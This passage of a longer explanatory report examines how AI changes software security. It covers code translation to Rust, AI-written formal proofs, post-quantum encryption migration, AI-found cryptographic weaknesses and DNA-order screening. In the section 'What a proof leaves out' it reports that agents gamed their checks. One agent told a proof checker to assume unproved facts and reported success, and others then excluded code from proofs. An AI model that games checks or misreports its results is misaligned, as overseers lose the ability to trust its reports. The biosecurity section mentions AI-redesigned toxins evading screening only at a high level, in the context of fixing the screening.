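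Their system, ACTOR, passed 325 of 338 cases in a benchmark built for TRACTOR. C2Rust, an older translator that follows fixed rules, passed 204. However, 128 of the cases are versions of a single program, and C2Rust failed all of them. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR 197, so AI did not make translation consistently more reliable. It did make the resulting code safer, since about half of ACTOR's code was "unsafe" Rust, compared with 70 percent of C2Rust's. Some unsafe code is unavoidable in a library that has to communicate with C programs.

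Most of these programs are also small. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) note that agents have succeeded with programs of hundreds to thousands of lines. They have built a tool to translate interpreters, which are programs that run other programs and are harder to translate. PHP is an interpreter, so a good tool of this kind could have a large effect on web security.

### Translations that passed their tests

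*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct translation as one that behaves like the original on all test inputs. It does not claim that the two programs are logically equivalent.

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, ran the published output of eleven AI translators, including ACTOR, on new inputs and found defects in the output of all eleven. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, a translation of *tail*, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when a user asked for the last three bytes.

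The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the defect. A formal tool had approved 21 of them without ever reaching the comparison, because of how it was set up. The true number of defects is probably higher, because when Hassnain planted errors, the new tests caught 91 percent of them for one translator but only 20 percent for another.

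Most of these defects are not security holes, and some of the translators are a few years old. But few people will replace a working program with one that prints the wrong part of a file. Memory-safe code can also still be insecure. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some types of vulnerability in the C code remained after translation.

More computing can help here. Hassnain recommends comparing every output on inputs the translator never saw, and releasing exactly the version that passed. Developers can also test their check on translations they know are wrong, to see whether it catches the errors. Hassnain's survey found that developers had done this for only one of 34 translators. An AI agent could do all of this work in hours.

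### A kernel in 102 days

The effort required has fallen most for writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They proved that its kernel keeps to its internal rules whatever other programs do, even if the power fails during a disk write. They also proved what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that comes with it.

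| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Work on the proof | about 20 person-years | two researchers, 102 days |
| Work per line of code | about 4 hours | at most 15 minutes |

The seL4 team's own 2009 figure of 20 person-years includes building the tools. The last row assumes a working year of 220 eight-hour days, and that both xv6 researchers worked eight hours on each of the 102 days. On these assumptions, human work per line fell by a factor of about 16. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, or under half a dollar a line, and also rented cloud computers.

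The comparison is rough because the two teams proved different things. The xv6 kernel runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs harder, and nobody had designed it to be verified. But its theorem, unlike later seL4 proofs, does not rule out one program spying on another's data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also know xv6 and formal verification unusually well, so another team might have needed longer.

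*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar gain for encryption software that AI agents both wrote and proved. One component took about six hours of supervision, versus about six weeks for a junior developer on a comparable job. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold reduction in human time but calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of the software, the proofs cover only errors such as reading outside a list and do not show that the program computes the right result.

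For emergency patches, how long a proof takes to repair matters more than how long it took to write. Any change to xv6 alters the finished program and breaks many of the proofs about it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. The slowest update took 12.2 hours. At that speed, repairing a proof would add little to the 71 days that PHP's maintainers and their partners needed for the October patches.

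Proving large programs correct is still impractical. Linux has about 40 million lines, and at 15 minutes a line, proving it correct would take more than 5,000 person-years. The total could be far higher, because research on earlier proofs suggests that their length grows with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. Better models will presumably reduce the work, but for now proofs make most sense for small, critical programs.

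### What a proof leaves out

The specification for the list program requires only that the program not read outside the list. A program that ignores the list and always answers 0 would satisfy it. Somebody has to add that the answer must be the sum, and for real software it is much harder to know what to add.

Philipp's agents made a mistake of this kind in a program for SSH, a standard way to log in to remote computers. They swapped two of the inputs used to compute the encryption keys. The checker accepted every proof because no specification mentioned the order of the inputs. In a test with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection started normally, but the first encrypted message failed.

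A theorem can also be proved and still guarantee nothing useful. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the parts were finished, and it answered that one was not. The theorem that files survive a power failure relied on the assumption that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about a user's files. The agents had recorded this in their notes, but the researchers had not read that far.

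Agents also sometimes cheat. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete a proof, it set the checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. In TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues found a translation that contained safe and unsafe versions of the same function, but the program used only the unsafe one. A person had to notice each of these tricks, although software could search for the known ones.

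AI has shortened the work on specifications much less than the work on proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were bad at choosing useful abstractions, such as reasoning about files instead of individual bytes on the disk. Several times an agent worked for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers understood the problem better and restarted it with a more precise goal. The researchers' instructions totaled about 160,000 words. Agents helped by trying to prove rough specifications, since the failed attempts revealed what was missing, and by criticizing one another's plans. But a person who understands the treatment still has to confirm any specification of what a pump should do for a patient.

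Proofs about software also depend on a description of the hardware. The xv6 project used the official model of the RISC-V processor design and found errors in both the model and a tool that translates it for another checker. Tests against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor then revealed 35 discrepancies, many of them in the researchers' own models of other components. Philipp's proofs apply to the source code, so an ordinary compiler could still introduce an error when it produces the finished program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this by proving their theorem about the finished program.

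Some attacks use physical effects that the software's specification doesn't cover. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, exploit the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, and Wallach notes that rewriting everything in Rust would not stop them. Buterin wants manufacturers to verify critical hardware too, and expects AI to make this much easier. But a verified chip protects only the machines that contain it. Recent Macs and iPhones have hardware that catches many memory errors, and Wallach asks what to do about all the older computers.

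### More code, written faster

The number of flaws in the world's software depends on how much software there is. If AI halved the number of flaws per thousand lines but developers wrote three times as much code, the total number of flaws would rise by 50 percent. Buterin's second exception allows for this, since he expects companies to use much of the gain from AI to write more code.

The translations that Hassnain re-tested were written by AI, and their quality varied greatly. In one translator's output, 48 of 305 functions were defective. In another's, only 6 of 286 published files were defective, and all six were released by mistake after the translator's own check had rejected them. Most of these errors were mistakes of logic, which a safe language would not have prevented.

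Developers could ask an AI agent for a proof along with the code. This takes less work than proving old code, because the agent can write the program so that it is easy to prove. But Philipp warns that an agent that writes the program, the specification and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in all three. The best protection against this is independent testing, such as connecting the program to someone else's software.

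Another option is to accept that most new code will have flaws and to limit the damage they can do. CoinEx's *Vitalik* reports that Buterin expects software to divide into a "secure core and insecure periphery". The core would be small and verified, and everything else would run in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions. The xv6 project includes a working example, with a theorem that any program a user runs in the sandbox can't damage the kernel or change files that the user hasn't opened for it. The program can still print a fake command prompt and trick the user into typing something secret.

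So Buterin's second exception does not necessarily defeat his argument. A flawed game on a phone does little harm if the core prevents it from reading bank details. But the core has to be almost free of flaws, and most phones and computers run on kernels with millions of lines of unverified code.

### Replacing what is already installed

Wallach thinks it is harder to show that a translation is equivalent to the original code than to produce it. TRACTOR has to convince developers to give up code they have used for years, and many old projects have few tests that could show the new code behaves the same way. AI can supply more tests, and perhaps eventually proofs. Developers still have to decide whether to switch, and then maintain machine-written code in a language they may not know well. TRACTOR therefore also judges whether the Rust code is readable.

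A translated library can keep the old interface, so a project can replace one piece at a time and return to the old version if something breaks. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the parts of a program that interpret incoming files and messages, because attackers can reach them most easily. In regulated industries, the tools also need approval. Several companies sell versions of Rust qualified for use in cars, but versions for aircraft and trains are still to come.

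Owners then have to install the new version, which for pumps and controllers takes as long as installing a patch, but they may have to install updates less often. Suppose a hospital's pumps would need ten security updates over their remaining life, one for each flaw, and each update took 14 weeks of work, for a total of 140 weeks. If a rewrite removed seven of the flaws, the hospital would install the rewritten firmware and three later updates, which would take 56 weeks. The saving would be smaller if the manufacturer bundled several fixes into each update, or if the rewrite introduced new flaws.

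The manufacturer also has to decide that the rewrite is worth paying for. AI has lowered the price, but a company that has stopped selling a pump gains little from improving it. If the company no longer exists, perhaps nobody has the source code to translate.

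## Replacing the world's encryption

Nearly every connected device contains encryption software, including old pumps and controllers whose makers have stopped supporting them. Owners now have to replace part of this software on almost every device because a large quantum computer could break it. Browsers and phones have already received much of the replacement in ordinary updates, but other equipment needs new chips or a visit from a technician. The work became more urgent in December 2026, when US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use.

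### What public-key encryption protects

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers need to agree on a secret key, even though they start with no shared secret and others may be listening. The browser also needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. Public-key encryption provides the key through a key exchange and the evidence through a digital signature. The computers then use the key to scramble the data with a faster method, usually AES, which quantum computers threaten much less.

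A key exchange lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key even if a listener sees every message. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 7, calculates 5⁷ and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 17. The bank secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The browser then calculates 10⁷ and the bank 17³, and both get the remainder 14, which is their key.

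A listener who saw 17 and 10 would have to work out the secret powers. This is easy with small numbers, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer. Most websites now use a variant based on elliptic curves, which needs shorter keys. RSA, an older method still common in signatures, relies on the fact that it is hard to find two large prime numbers from their product alone.

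Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find mathematical shortcuts.

### Quantum computers and the new methods

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both kinds of problem. His method can factor 15, for example, using the powers of 7. Divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat in the same order, so the repeating sequence has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. An ordinary computer can't find the length of the repeating sequence for a 600-digit number in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could.

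No quantum computer can break today's public-key encryption yet, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have one that can. Replacing key exchange is therefore more urgent than replacing signatures, because a forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts that type of signature when it is forged.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Such a problem can be pictured as a set of equations with small errors, like "3x + 5y is about 21". School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but with hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow at every step of the calculation until they hide the answer.

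### How browsers and large networks switched

Cloudflare turned on an early version of post-quantum key exchange for the websites on its network in October 2022. Google made it the default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, Firefox followed later that year, and Apple added it to its operating systems in September 2025. By October 2025, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network used it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, estimates that about 70 percent of UK internet traffic does, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

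The switch was easy because nobody had to coordinate it. A browser offers both methods at the start of a connection, and a server that doesn't support the new one uses the old one. Most browsers combine the two, so an attacker has to break both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM to get the key. Some connections failed at first because an ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes instead of 32, and certain servers and firewalls couldn't handle the longer opening message. Their owners had to update them, but users noticed little.

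Post-quantum key exchange reached half of Cloudflare's human traffic about 14 months after NIST published its final standard. The PHP2Shell patches reached about half of the affected organizations in a week, but they were a response to an emergency, and the change in encryption was not. The figures for key exchange also count traffic, not devices. A few browsers and networks carry most of the world's web traffic, so millions of machines could still use only the old methods even when the new ones cover 70 percent of traffic.

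### Certificates, terminals, chips and satellites

Signatures and built-in equipment take longer. Each kind of equipment has to go through inventory, testing, certification and replacement, but the difficult step varies.

| Equipment | Inventory | Testing and certification | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | easy on public sites, harder inside companies | browser makers and issuers must agree on a format | automatic on many sites |
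| Payment terminals | the maker has to say what is inside | laboratories test against card-industry rules | shop by shop |
| Security chips | often hidden inside other products | approved laboratories, often for a year or more | usually with the whole device |
| Satellites | few and well documented | on a copy on the ground | by radio if the hardware allows, otherwise with the next launch |
| Industrial devices | documents may be missing | first the supplier, then the plant | at a planned shutdown |

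A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted company that a particular key belongs to a particular website. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and opening a website usually involves several signatures. Google and Cloudflare began testing a more compact certificate format in 2025. Issuers also need certified equipment to store their signing keys. Even after a site has a new certificate, an attacker who can forge the old kind can impersonate the site to any device that still accepts it. Browser makers therefore have to switch off the old signatures at some point, and every television or cash register that supports only the old ones will then lose its connection.

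Much of the encryption that protects card PINs in a payment terminal already uses shared keys, so it is less exposed to quantum computers. But the terminal also uses signatures to check new software and, for some purchases, the card itself. If the terminal's processor and memory can handle ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, the maker can send an update after certification; otherwise someone has to deliver a new terminal to the shop.

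Security chips cause the same difficulty in passports, servers and cars. Many use a permanent key to check the first software the device runs. The key is permanent so that an intruder can't replace it, but this means the owner can't replace it either. A satellite may accept new software by radio, but nobody will visit one in a high orbit to change a chip, and it may stay in service for 15 years. Industrial controllers last for decades, and their owners can rarely stop the plant to replace them.

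Replacing equipment only when it wears out would be cheapest but slow. If a retailer's terminals last eight years, all of them will be ready by the end of 2030 only if the retailer has bought suitable models since the end of 2022, about 20 months before the standards existed. A satellite launched in January 2027 with a chip that can't change its signatures may still use the same ones in 2042. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns buyers that equipment without the new methods could later need "costly hardware replacement" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

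### The deadlines

President Trump signed an executive order on 22 June 2026 that sets deadlines for US federal agencies to replace the encryption in their most important systems. According to The Hacker News (2026), the previous target for the whole government was 2035. Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish their other systems.

| | US federal agencies | UK organizations |
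|---|---|---|
| Inventory and plan | after guidance due in September 2026 | 2028 |
| Most important systems | key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | the end of 2030 |
| Everything else | 2035 | 2035 |

The US order excludes national security systems, which have their own schedule. Each agency had 30 days to name a person to lead the work, according to dig.watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. It must then review its inventory and submit a plan. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From strategy to implementation* argues that the order moves federal policy from planning to carrying out the work.

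Progress with web traffic is easy to measure because the two computers choose their encryption method in the open at the start of each connection. Organizations can't measure progress with terminals and chips until they have an inventory, which those in Britain have until 2028 to complete. The 70 percent figure describes the easy part of the job, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone will meet the deadlines.

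### AI attacks on the new methods

AI has been testing the replacements while people install them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. Cryptographers had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, though the newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had known of the attack since June and so had weeks to check it. Nobody depended on HAWK yet, so withdrawing it didn't disrupt any users.

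On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice encryption. The fourth contains a quantum algorithm for the type of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on, and in theory it is much faster than earlier algorithms on very large keys. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that, at the key sizes people use, the algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks.

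An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. For n = 256, the logarithm is 8 and its cube is 512, so the new attack takes 2⁵¹² steps, far more than the old attack's 2²⁵⁶. For n = 4,096, the logarithm is 12 and its cube is 1,728, so the new attack takes 2¹⁷²⁸ steps, far fewer than the old attack's 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

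Anthropic showed the papers to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, which found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue the migration. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC also advised organizations to continue, on the existing timetable.

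Anthropic wrote that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose regular patterns keep keys short. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, adds that the results do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. It would therefore be unwise to install equipment that will be limited to ML-KEM for the next 20 years. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for key exchange.

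### Unpublished weaknesses in today's encryption

A separate discovery caused the alarm in December. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration at once. The next day Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers.

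Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name an algorithm, have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

Outsiders have tried to guess the algorithm from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for several methods, including common elliptic curves, and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious because the NSA usually recommends only one method from each family,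 so leaving out the others does not mean they are insecure. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not call any of the listed methods broken, and that US national security systems are already barred from using them.

The seriousness of the threat is also disputed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA, on its own, called the discoveries a "significant threat". That assessment and the calmer joint statement could both be right if only a government could afford the attack. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to use it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

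If Valsorda is right, the early switch by browsers has already improved security. An attacker who broke the elliptic curve in a combined key exchange would still have to break ML-KEM. Browsers added ML-KEM to protect against quantum computers, but it would also protect against a mathematical discovery that breaks the curve without one. Traffic recorded before the switch and most website signatures would have no such protection.

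Secrecy makes the remaining work harder. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the problem are not allowed to talk, which leaves everyone else to rely on hints. Naming the weak algorithm would let administrators replace it first, but it would also show attackers where to look.

### The dispute over pausing the research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarized in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the findings, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters reported that all three leading companies had complied, with Anthropic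 holding back such work since October and Google since November. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal 2026) reports that the agency is also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at important findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement, although both have reportedly paused such research.

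The discovery supports Goldwasser's second point. Two companies found weaknesses separately, as two teams had found the PHP flaw 18 days apart, so a third company could probably do it too. But both companies used unreleased models, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind even the public ones. A pause by the leading companies might therefore delay an attack by some months, which would help a browser maker but be of little use to a satellite owner.

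A broad pause would also stop researchers from testing the replacements. Claude found the weakness in HAWK before anyone had built HAWK into a chip. If it had been found in 2032, owners might have had to replace their equipment twice. It makes more sense to restrict the development of working attacks on encryption now in use and let researchers keep testing the replacements.

### When the deadline moves

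Suppose an organization is due to finish its migration at the end of 2030 and expects an attack to become possible at the end of 2035, which leaves five years to spare. If a discovery at the end of 2026 brings the attack forward to the end of 2028, the organization will be exposed for two years, even though its equipment hasn't changed. To finish in time, it would have to do the remaining four years of work in two.

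Recorded messages are more vulnerable, because no later update can protect a copy that a spy already has. A medical record sent in December 2026 that must stay secret for ten years would become readable one year too early in the first case and eight years too early in the second.

Unlike an ordinary vulnerability, a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, including those written without mistakes. An AI may find such a weakness in days or weeks, and that single discovery can make obsolete the equipment that took decades to install.

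Some organizations can also migrate sooner than planned. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, within seven months. They have skilled staff and probably little old equipment, and they have not yet finished the work. Still, the change suggests that many organizations' dates depend on priorities as much as on technical limits. The NCSC has kept its timetable, but Whitehouse insists the dates "aren't optional".

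### Where AI can save time

Making an inventory of the encryption in use is mostly reading, which suits AI. The NSA wants operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates. An AI agent can search source code, configuration files and samples of network traffic for these algorithms, and compare the results with purchase records. It can't see inside a sealed chip, so the supplier still has to say which algorithms the chip uses, and somebody may have to walk through the building to find devices that are missing from the records.

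AI can also rewrite programs to use the new methods. Changing the call to an encryption library may take one line, but the longer keys and signatures can overflow message formats and database fields elsewhere. An agent can find and test these places quickly. Independent tests are still needed, because a mistake like the swapped inputs in Philipp's SSH program can pass every proof. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organizations to build systems whose algorithms are easy to change. If programmers do this during the current rewrite, they could later replace ML-KEM by changing a setting.

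Proofs of security are harder to interpret. Cryptographers usually prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but they can't prove that nobody will ever find a fast solution to that problem. AI can write and check such proofs, and it can search for attacks before NIST approves a scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real than real ones. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, but experts need much longer to judge a claimed small speed-up of an impractical attack, even with a machine-checked proof.

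The savings depend on how much of a project is such work. Suppose a payment company needs 12 months for its inventory, 12 for programming, 12 for certification and 60 to replace its terminals. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls from 96 months to about 74. A project that starts in January 2027 would then finish in early 2033 instead of at the end of 2034, still more than two years after the date for the most important systems.

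To finish sooner, the company has to replace terminals before they wear out, starting with those that handle the most money. In some places it can also put a new device in front of old ones. For example, a gateway at a factory can apply post-quantum encryption to all traffic bound for other sites with similar gateways, without any change to the controllers inside. One technician can install it in a day. The gateway doesn't protect a chip that uses an old signature scheme to verify its software.

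## Screening DNA orders and making vaccines

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check requests for dangerous sequences. This screening hinders people trying to make a pathogen or toxin, and the companies can update the software about as easily as a browser maker can add a new encryption method. A vaccine, which protects people once a disease is spreading, also starts as information on a computer, but people then have to test, manufacture, ship and inject it.

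### How suppliers check an order

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually needs DNA that carries the instructions for it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the scientist sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships a vial within days. A careful supplier first checks that the customer works for a real institution and has a plausible reason for the order. Software also compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins before the DNA is made. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may question the customer, refuse the sale or inform the authorities.

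An order that matches a dangerous sequence is rarely a sign of crime, because people who develop vaccines and treatments need such DNA too. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the large supplier Twist Bioscience, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025).

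Screening DNA orders requires a list of dangerous sequences. Governments' lists are not organized by sequence, so the suppliers' association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, curates a shared database. In 2025 it created a separate body to continue the work with a wider group of experts.

The software flags sequences that resemble ones already known to be harmful. A protein is a chain of building blocks of 20 kinds. Their order, or sequence, determines how the chain folds, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. An average chain has about 300 blocks, so there are 20³⁰⁰ possible chains of that length, a number with 391 digits, and no list could contain every harmful one. Checking for similarity works well as long as proteins that do the same thing have similar sequences.

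### A flaw in the software and its repair

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI could weaken the screening of DNA orders. Freely available design tools could change a toxin's sequence enough to escape notice while keeping its predicted shape much the same. When two large suppliers ran thousands of these designs through their screening software, it missed them.

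Wittmann, Horvitz and others, including staff of DNA suppliers and screening companies, published a larger study in *Science* on 2 October 2025. They chose 72 harmful proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, and used AI tools to design about 76,000 new versions. They predicted each version's shape with another program to identify those most likely to still work. They then compared how many of these the screening tools flagged before and after an update.

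Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools recognized nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the rewritten ones. After the update, they missed about 3 percent. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the tools had differed widely before the update and in some cases had flagged barely any of the most plausible designs.

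All of this took place on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Michigan Public reports that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the work but asked which vulnerabilities remain unknown. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the updated software held up in harder tests but would fail if design tools became much better.

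Wittmann recalls that the main screening platforms had the first fix "within a week, two weeks" of the discovery. But it covered only one toxin, and the team needed to know whether the same changes would work for others. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a version for suppliers around the world. The team told the suppliers' association about the flaw and the updated software in about July 2024, about nine months after the discovery.

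Publication took even longer because the team spent well over a year deciding what to reveal. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team delayed disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the updates, and a non-profit now decides which researchers may see the sensitive data. As with PHP2Shell, the defenders wrote code quickly and spent most of the time on testing and coordination. Microsoft does not say what share of suppliers had installed the update by any given date, so the deployment lag is unknown.

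Horvitz imagines screening software that updates itself in the background, as Windows does. This is realistic for a supplier that already screens. A faulty update may flag harmless orders or miss a dangerous one, but it doesn't stop an infusion pump, as a faulty update to a medical device could. Diggans would like to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools used in it were already two years old when it was published.

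### Suppliers that don't screen

Software updates don't help if a company has no screening software. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. About a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and a ninth in the EU. The suppliers' association has just over 40 members, all of which have agreed to screen orders. Some companies outside it also screen.

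At this stage, getting more suppliers to screen orders matters more than improving the software. Suppose 40 percent of suppliers screen and their software catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier then has a 36 percent chance of being caught. Perfect software would raise this to 40 percent, while doubling the number of suppliers that screen would raise it to 72 percent.

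IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. In its model, which allows for repeated attempts and for people who give up because they fear discovery, screening achieves little until 50 to 60 percent of suppliers take part, after which the benefit rises quickly. There is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the model's thresholds are informed guesses. Diggans thinks the number of people who try to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero".

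The lack of cases also explains why some companies don't screen orders. They would pay for the checks, while the benefit would go to everyone else. Software for checking sequences is free or cheap, but checking customers takes staff time. AI helps deploy this defense by making customer checks cheaper. A study that IFP cites found that AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

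Some laboratories have a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the spot, so no supplier sees the order. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but somebody has to update or replace the ones already in laboratories, as with old pumps and controllers. IFP found nobody in the world who works full-time on securing these machines.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

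The US government announced its first framework for screening DNA orders on 29 April 2024. It required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be fully in force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization that campaigns for such rules.

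The new policy is stricter. NIST will test the screening software and the suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized.

However, the policy doesn't bind companies and laboratories that take no federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that it also leaves out the benchtop machines already in use (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but don't have to. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding is uncertain.

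Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of US companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers would benefit from such a law because competitors that skip the checks can charge less.

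Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024, and its government has named mandatory screening as a priority. The EU's planned Biotech Act contains a screening requirement. IFP reported in June 2026 that governments had yet to put such mandates into effect. It cites a British analysis estimating that every pound spent on mandatory screening would save £3.50, though the estimate depends heavily on how likely one thinks a man-made pandemic is.

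US screening rules may spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. In at least one case, a German supplier has already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

The main platforms had a first fix within two weeks of the 2023 discovery. American researchers won't have to buy from suppliers with government-tested screening until four years after it, and even then the rule will cover only part of the US market. Nobody has shown that AI can get ministries to agree on a regulation sooner, although it can draft one in an afternoon.

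IFP recommends screening mainly to gain time until vaccines, protective equipment and other physical defenses are ready. Gronvall also considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics as well.

### Two days of design in a year of work

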